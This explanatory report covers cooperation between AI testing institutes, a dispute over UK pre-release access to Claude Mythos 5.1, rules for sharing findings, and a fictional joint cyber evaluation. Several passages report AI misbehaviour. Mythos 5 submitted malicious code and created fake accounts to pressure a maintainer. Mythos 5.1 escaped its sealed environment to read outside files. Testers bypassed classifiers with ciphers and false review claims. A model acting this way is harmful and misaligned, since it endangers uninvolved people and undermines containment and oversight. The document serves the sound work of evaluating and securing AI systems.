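In 2025 the two institutes spent more time trying to defeat developers' safeguards. The American institute's attack on ChatGPT Agent was part of this work. UK AISI concentrated on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the UK testers versions of the models without safeguards and details of how the protections worked, so they could look for weak points instead of guessing.

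Anthropic gave both institutes access to its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous material. The testers got harmful requests past the classifiers by disguising the text with ciphers or by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request. One attack worked so widely that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

This kind of cooperation suits two institutes because different people think of different tricks, and the developer can check each one by trying it. It is also relatively easy politically, because the developer wants to fix the weakness and neither government has to accept the other's opinion of how dangerous the model is. Accounts of it come mostly from the companies, though, and they had little reason to describe weaknesses they hadn't fixed.

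### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the American institute had dropped from its own name that June.

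The network has run three joint exercises that were mainly about testing methods. In the first, in 2024, members tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its answers in several languages and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, and so could techniques for running a model more cheaply. Two institutes that download the same model can therefore be testing slightly different things.

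Singapore led the second exercise, which examined safeguards in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, the reported rates will be 9% and 6%. The model will look safer in Telugu only because the grader misses more harmful answers in that language. Institutes can correct for this by having fluent speakers grade a sample in each language.

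Translation can cause a similar error. A literal translation may turn a realistic criminal request into one that nobody would make, so the model's refusal is weak evidence that it would refuse a local criminal.

The third exercise, published in 2025, covered AI agents, which take a series of actions with tools instead of only answering a question. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on cyber attacks. The participants gave tasks from public tests to both open and closed models, and focused on how to test agents rather than on ranking the models.

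Institutes' tests can differ in more ways when they test agents. One team may allow an agent 20 steps and another 100, or one team's web browser may crash halfway through a task. The final score would show only that the agent failed, so participants had to read the record of what the agent did at each step. A grader who looked only at the final result would also miss an agent that leaked a password early on and then failed its task.

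The published accounts of the second and third exercises name participants from nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States. The network can teach institutes to run comparable tests without American help, but it has no power to get them access to an unreleased American model.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. On 9 September, Kelly relayed a Financial Times report that the company had not let UK AISI test the model before release, although similar American organisations had tested it. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government.

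An explanation emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

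A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in software, because giving more people access before those flaws are repaired could put government computers at risk. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and a British tester might find a flaw that the Americans missed.

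According to Stan, the official also gave a broader reason: the developers are American, and Washington already had this policy for every new frontier model. That reasoning would apply to any foreign tester, however careful. It also seems to conflict with UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch. American testers may have already finished with that model, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

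Anthropic may have had reasons for its decision besides the request. In July, during UK AISI's cyber tests, models had acted against real, uninvolved people. In the worst case, according to UK AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Nobody was harmed. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident. A developer could sensibly wait for better containment before handing over a stronger model, but that wouldn't explain why the White House made the same request of OpenAI.

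The accounts also differ on how firm the request was. Stan says the White House asked the companies to stop sharing, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it "ordered" them to. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, whose foreign users Washington had cut off in June.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House was again allowing American developers to give UK AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits the change to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies covered. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report.

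Some evidence suggests that access did return. A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 has no section on UK AISI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), lists a section called "UK AISI Testing" in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. That section is in the chapter on whether the model behaves as intended, so it doesn't establish that the institute was also able to repeat its cyber tests, the subject of the American concern.

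It is also unclear whether Britain can now start testing at the same time as the Americans or must wait until they finish. Waiting could make the access much less useful. Suppose an ability appears in 10% of attempts and a full attempt takes a day. Testers with 20 days have an 88% chance of seeing it at least once, but those with only the last five days before release have a 41% chance.

The episode lasted about six weeks, and one minister's lobbying seems to have ended it. A smaller country might not have succeeded. The 2024 memorandum did not prevent the dispute, and another White House official could still call to ask that American testers go first.

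### Who controls a shared finding

Even when institutes have access to models, they will want to exchange results that only one of them can obtain. Intelligence agencies have a long-standing rule for such exchanges, called originator control, under which whoever supplies information decides who else may see it and what they may use it for. If the United States gives Britain a secret report, Britain can't pass it to France or use it in court without American permission.

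The rule builds trust because a supplier can share something sensitive without losing control of it. Canada's federal police neglected the rule after the 2001 attacks, when they gave American agencies files on Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, without attaching the usual restrictions on their use. Some of the information was wrong. In 2002 the United States sent Arar to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found in 2006 that the files had very likely contributed to the American decision to send him there.

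But the same rule can keep information from someone who badly needs it. In 2003 a Hamburg court convicted Mounir el-Motassadeq of helping the 11 September hijackers. The defence wanted evidence from Ramzi bin al-Shibh, a plotter in American custody. The United States would not let the court question bin al-Shibh, and it had given Germany's intelligence services material from his interrogations on condition that nobody use it in court. A higher court overturned the conviction in 2004 because the trial judges had not properly allowed for the missing evidence. A court convicted Motassadeq again after a retrial.

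In AI testing, the excluded party might be a third country's institute or a hospital. Suppose the American institute gives UK AISI the log of a test in which a model broke into a common brand of hospital server. UK AISI realises that Japanese hospitals use the same server. Under originator control, it must ask the American institute before it warns Japan, and the American institute may have to ask the developer.

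Joint findings are harder still, because they have several originators. If the American institute, UK AISI and the developer must all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing within a week, the warning has only a $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ chance of going out within that week. Often the obstacle will be an unanswered email rather than a refusal. If unanswered emails account for half of the failures and silence counts as consent, each party's chance rises to 90% and the combined chance to about 73%.

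UK AISI would be freer to warn others if it had found the weakness through its own testing, because it would then have to comply only with its own agreement with the developer. Separate tests therefore protect this freedom as well as a country's ability to catch mistakes.

### Terms to settle before testing

An agreement between institutes should deal with these matters before a model arrives:

| Matter | Possible term |
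|---|---|
| Start of access | Both institutes receive the same version on the same day |
| A government's request to delay | In writing, with a reason and an end date no more than ten days away |
| Containment | Each institute shows the other how it keeps a model away from outside systems |
| Incidents | Notice to the partner and the developer within 24 hours, and to anyone affected as soon as possible |
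| Onward sharing | The supplier controls full logs; the recipient may pass an agreed summary to named bodies |
| No reply to a sharing request | Counts as consent after five days, or one day if the danger is urgent |
| Comparison | Each institute records its finding before seeing the other's, then they exchange some tasks |
| Disagreement | Each publishes or reports its own conclusion |
| End of the agreement | Each may keep its own findings but must delete the partner's test questions |

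The developer also has to sign, or at least accept the parts that affect it. Otherwise an institute could promise to share a log that its contract with the developer requires it to keep private.

Institutes should inspect each other's containment rather than rely on promises alone. UK AISI has strengthened its isolation and monitoring since July, and it and Anthropic have published separate analyses of why the model misbehaved. The problem extends beyond one institute. Anthropic disclosed that during a partner's test, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sealed environment to read files outside it. Before sharing a dangerous model, each institute could let a partner's engineers spend a day trying to break out of its test network.

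The limit on delay is the hardest term to enforce, because no institute can bind its own president or prime minister. A written request would still help, because the foreign institute would have something definite to challenge and the developer would know whether its government was giving an order or expressing a preference. If the ten days pass without a new request, the developer should be free to hand over the model without asking again.

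## Running one 30-day test and checking the result

A fictional example shows how these rules fit into a calendar. The developer, the model, and their dates and scores are invented, but the studies cited are real. A developer called Alder plans to release Model R and first gives the government 30 days with it, the most that Executive Order 14409 asks for. An AI institute, a cyber agency and a nuclear laboratory each need 12 days with the model. A regulator won't run any tests, but it needs a summary it can act on before the release.

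### The timetable

| | Testing in sequence | Testing in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| AI institute | Days 1–12 | Days 1–12 |
| Cyber agency | Days 13–24 | Days 1–12 |
| Nuclear laboratory | Days 25–36 | Days 1–12 |
| Comparing results | Days 37–41 | Days 13–17 |
| Left for repeats and repairs | None | 13 days |

If the teams take turns, they need 36 days for testing. Alder takes the model back after 30, so the laboratory loses its last six days with it. No one compares results until after that.

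Parallel testing is harder on Alder, which has to supply three secure copies and keep engineers available to three teams at once. A fault in the delivered model would also spoil all three tests, so the teams spend the first morning on 20 easy tasks for which Alder has supplied the expected scores, and they stop if their scores don't match. The comparison can't start until the slowest team finishes, but if one team needs an extra week, six days remain for repeats and repairs.

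The whole plan looks like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Alder signs one access agreement; the teams agree on hazards and definitions; the coordinator names who must answer each finding |
| 1–12 | The teams test separately, then each submits a sealed judgement |
| 13–17 | The coordinator opens the judgements and the teams compare results |
| 18–23 | The teams run a second test where results conflict; Alder starts repairing its safeguards |
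| 24–25 | The teams write final judgements, dissents and a version for each reader |
| 26–28 | Testers attack the repaired safeguards; recipients reply |
| 29–30 | Spare |

Lawyers and classification reviewers start work on a draft on day 18 instead of waiting for the final text.

### Before the model arrives

The access agreement covers all three teams, gives Alder one contact for requests, and specifies the exact build of the model. Alder supplies a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does. If the model runs on Alder's own computers, the testers can't compute the code themselves, so Alder has to promise not to alter the build for 30 days. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how model evaluations fail, notes that confirming a result requires version-locked data and a common test procedure.

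Only the laboratory tests for knowledge of nuclear weapons, and only the institute covers biology and loss of control. All three test cyber ability, because failing to detect it would be serious and the laboratory already has hackers who help protect weapons plants. Each team uses its own tools and practice network.

The teams also have to agree on what counts as a serious cyber ability. They define it as taking over a practice company network from start to finish, with safeguards off and no human help, at least 10% of the time. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) describes what happened when the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office left "research and development" undefined. Its 16 sites interpreted the term differently, so the office couldn't be sure it was collecting consistent information.

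### Two teams against one

On day 13 the coordinator opens the sealed judgements.

| Team | Full takeovers | Its probability that Model R has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| AI institute | 8 of 20 | 95% |
| Cyber agency | 0 of 20 | 10% |
| Nuclear laboratory | 0 of 20 | 15% |

If the institute's successes are genuine, a majority vote would wrongly clear the model. The coordinator therefore works through the possible explanations, leaving the slowest check until last.

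| Possible explanation | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Different model versions | Compare the fingerprints | An hour |
| Grading error | Have an outsider rescore the logs without knowing whose they are | Two days |
| Weaker elicitation | Compare tools and limits, and see when the successes came | A day |
| Real difference in ability between tasks | Swap tools and practice networks | Six days |

The fingerprints show that Alder sent build 3 to the laboratory by mistake, while the other two teams had build 4. The laboratory's result is therefore weak evidence about the model Alder plans to release.

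This kind of confusion has already happened. In its first test of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI recorded 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts on one practice network, and later recorded 6 in 10 with a newer version of the same model. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time, but the newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites the two versions as one reason some people thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

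**Grading.** The outsider finds that in two of the institute's eight successes, the model read the target file from a backup folder that someone had forgotten to lock. It didn't take over the network in either case, so the institute's score falls to 6 of 20. GAO checked its own work in a similar way. One analyst classified the contents of each report GAO was studying, another independently verified the result, and a third helped to settle disagreements. This method suits questions such as whether the model reached a file, but it is much less suited to judging how dangerous the model is, because testers shouldn't have to reach a consensus on that.

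The outsider should also look for attempts that crashed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same research and office tasks using three scaffolds, the programs that supply a model with tools and organise its work. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. Counting attempts that crashed because of a software fault as wrong answers made this gap look like 14 points. On the easier tasks, it made a 3-point gap look like 13. One scaffold also had different tools from the others, so the way the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole gap.

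**Elicitation.** The institute and the cyber agency had the same build, and the institute's six remaining successes are genuine. If both teams had the same chance of success on every attempt, one team would get all six only about 2% of the time. Based on the logs, the different limits on each attempt seem a better explanation than luck. The institute let the model use 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, while the agency stopped it at 5 million. The institute's earliest success came after 12 million tokens, so with the agency's limit it would also have reported 0 of 20.

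Limits like the agency's are a common problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reported on ten models that UK AISI tested on 71 hacking challenges. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to benefit more from large budgets, so a limit that was adequate last year may hide an ability this year. But on one set of programming tasks, nearly doubling the usual limit raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

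The study's authors measure whether a score is still rising at the limit $L$ with

$$g = \frac{y(L) - y(L/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where $y(L)$ is the success rate, in per cent, within $L$ tokens. The result is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. The institute had 4 successes by 25 million tokens and 6 by 50 million, or 20% and 30%, so $g = 10/0.301 \approx 33$. The model would probably do better with more, and the institute should report 30% as a minimum.

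The agency had no successes at either point, so its $g$ is zero. A model that has reached its limit would give this result, but so would one that needs 12 million tokens to succeed. A team with no successes therefore can't use this formula to tell whether the model is incapable or the token budget was too small.

**Ability.** The agency objects that its practice network may simply be harder than the other team's. To check, each team tests on the other's network with its own tools and token limit, which takes 40 new attempts.

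| | Agency's network | Institute's network |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's tools, 5 million tokens | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Institute's tools, 50 million tokens | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The institute's set-up succeeds in 11 of 40 attempts and the agency's in 1 of 40. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand. The choice of network makes little difference, so the agency's low result was due to weak elicitation.

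If both set-ups had worked on the institute's network and failed on the agency's, the results would have reflected a real difference in the model's ability to take over the two kinds of network. The report should then state both results without averaging them.

The agency can't tell from the swap how much of the difference came from the tools and how much from the token limit, because both changed together. It doesn't need to know this to issue a warning, but it should find out before its next test. Meanwhile, the laboratory repeats its test on build 4 with its own tools and gets 4 of 20. This is better confirmation than the agency's 5 of 20, which relied on the institute's tools.

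### The dissent and the regulator's summary

By day 24 all three teams accept that Model R has the ability as they defined it. The laboratory's cyber lead still dissents from the proposed warning to companies, because nobody was defending the practice networks, and puts the chance that the model could take over a defended one at only 30%. UK AISI attached a similar caution to its first Mythos results, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The coordinator includes the dissent in every version of the report, whatever its level of secrecy.

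The regulator mostly needs to know about the product that customers will get. Its version might read:

> With its safeguards off, Model R (build 4) took over undefended practice networks in 15 of 60 attempts when testers gave it enough computing power. With the safeguards on, testers got serious help with an attack in 6 of 30 tries. Alder has changed the safeguards, and testers will try the new version 30 times and send the result by 9 a.m. on day 28. One team doubts that the model could take over a defended network. The institute holds the signed logs. The head of enforcement should reply by 5 p.m. on day 28, saying whether the new safeguards meet the rule or what else Alder must do.

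On day 28 the testers report no successes in 30 tries. The true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and the regulator has to decide whether that is low enough.

The summary also mentions the computing limit because the success rate means little without it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test configuration if it leaves out how testers got the model to show that ability.

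### How inspectors judged ODNI in 2008

An auditor who reviews this programme a year later will find a signed agreement and a timetable, but these won't prove that the teams worked well together. ODNI's inspector general faced the same problem in 2008 and dealt with it partly by interviewing staff.

According to the ODNI Office of the Inspector General's *Critical Intelligence Community Management Challenges* (2008), most interviewees, both at ODNI and in the agencies, couldn't clearly explain ODNI's role. Agencies complained of duplicate requests and conflicting messages. Many disputes over responsibilities remained unresolved, and agencies that failed to collaborate faced few or no consequences.

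In March 2007 the DNI ordered staff to carry out, by July, all of the inspectors' recommendations on sharing sensitive reports. Sixteen months after that deadline, the inspectors found that staff had not fully carried out any of them. More than 20 draft directives were still under review at ODNI, some after more than two years. The CIA had a formal process for tracking its responses to inspectors' recommendations, but ODNI did not.

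Edward Maguire, the inspector general, described the same pattern to Congress in April 2009, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Management Issues in the Intelligence Community* (2009). Two of the office's studies had received no formal response, despite deadlines, although Maguire thought nobody disagreed with them. Working groups tended to set their own timetables without pressure from above. He advised the DNI and Congress to "insist on deliverables and insist on deadlines".

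Some of the complaints came from agencies that had reasons to resent ODNI, and interviews are better for revealing confusion than for measuring results. The inspectors also credited ODNI with improvements such as A-Space, and the DNI signed the main directive on sharing two months after their report. But the inspectors also had reason to be cautious in their criticism, because the DNI could abolish their office and the DNI's staff controlled when the report went to Congress. Congress received it about two months late. In 2010, Congress created a separate inspector general for the intelligence agencies by law.

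GAO asks whether a joint programme has a leader, an agreed way to make decisions, written agreements and a way to track progress. Managers can answer most of these questions by producing a document, so an auditor should also ask staff. For example, the auditor could ask five testers separately who decides when two teams disagree. If they give three different names, the written agreement isn't working.

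The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023) describes similar confusion in Britain. It cites a government survey with 229 responses from officials involved in joint work, in which 49% had trouble finding the right person to contact in another department. It also warns that an unusual double reporting line in England's COVID-19 testing programme risked confusing decisions. A tester on loan to a joint team could easily have the same problem.

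### Six measures and how to game them

An auditor can add some numbers to the interviews. The results here are again invented.

| Measure | Model R | How an office could game it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from access to report | 25 | Start the clock late, or send a thin report | Start when the first team gets a working model; read a sample of reports |
| Repeated requests to the developer | 2 | Ask by phone, or do without something it needs | Use the developer's own count |
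| Share of findings reproduced | 1 of 4; nobody retested the other 3 | Retest only easy findings, or reuse the first team's tools | Let the auditor choose some findings at random |
| Dissents recorded | 1 | Discourage them, or add trivial ones | Compare final judgements with the sealed ones |
| Findings answered on time | 2 of 3 | Promise action that never happens | Check again after 60 days |
| Abilities discovered only after release | Not yet known | Stop looking, or predict every possible ability | Count outsiders' discoveries; require a probability for each prediction |

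The reproduction measure needs the most care. On day 13 the agency and the laboratory appeared to have reproduced each other's finding that Model R was harmless. Both were wrong about build 4, one because of a low token limit and the other because it had tested a different build. To prevent a careless office from reporting a perfect score, a retest should count only if it used the right build and a different method.

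There should be no target number of dissents, because any target would encourage people to invent or suppress them. A better warning sign is a team that moves from 10% to 90% between its sealed and final judgements without naming the evidence that changed its mind. The agency could point to the swapped tests as its evidence.

To get findings answered, managers could make a timely reply part of the recipient's annual appraisal. GAO reports that the Agriculture Department did something similar when it took over a biological research facility, including the success of the transfer in its leaders' performance standards.

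An outside auditor couldn't yet calculate most of these figures for the American programme. When the White House finished its testing framework in August, an official did not immediately say how the government would report results or what metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

Abilities discovered after release come closest to showing whether testing worked, but they take time to appear and there are few of them. An office that misses two abilities a year on average will miss one or none in about 40% of years by chance, so one good year is weak evidence that its testing works. Each apparent miss also needs the same checks as the original conflict. Suppose the testers reported that Model R took over networks 30% of the time using 50 million tokens, and that the rate was still rising. If a researcher later gets it to succeed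 half the time using 200 million tokens, the testers didn't miss that ability. If they had reported only "30%", without the token count or the trend, the auditor should count it as a miss.
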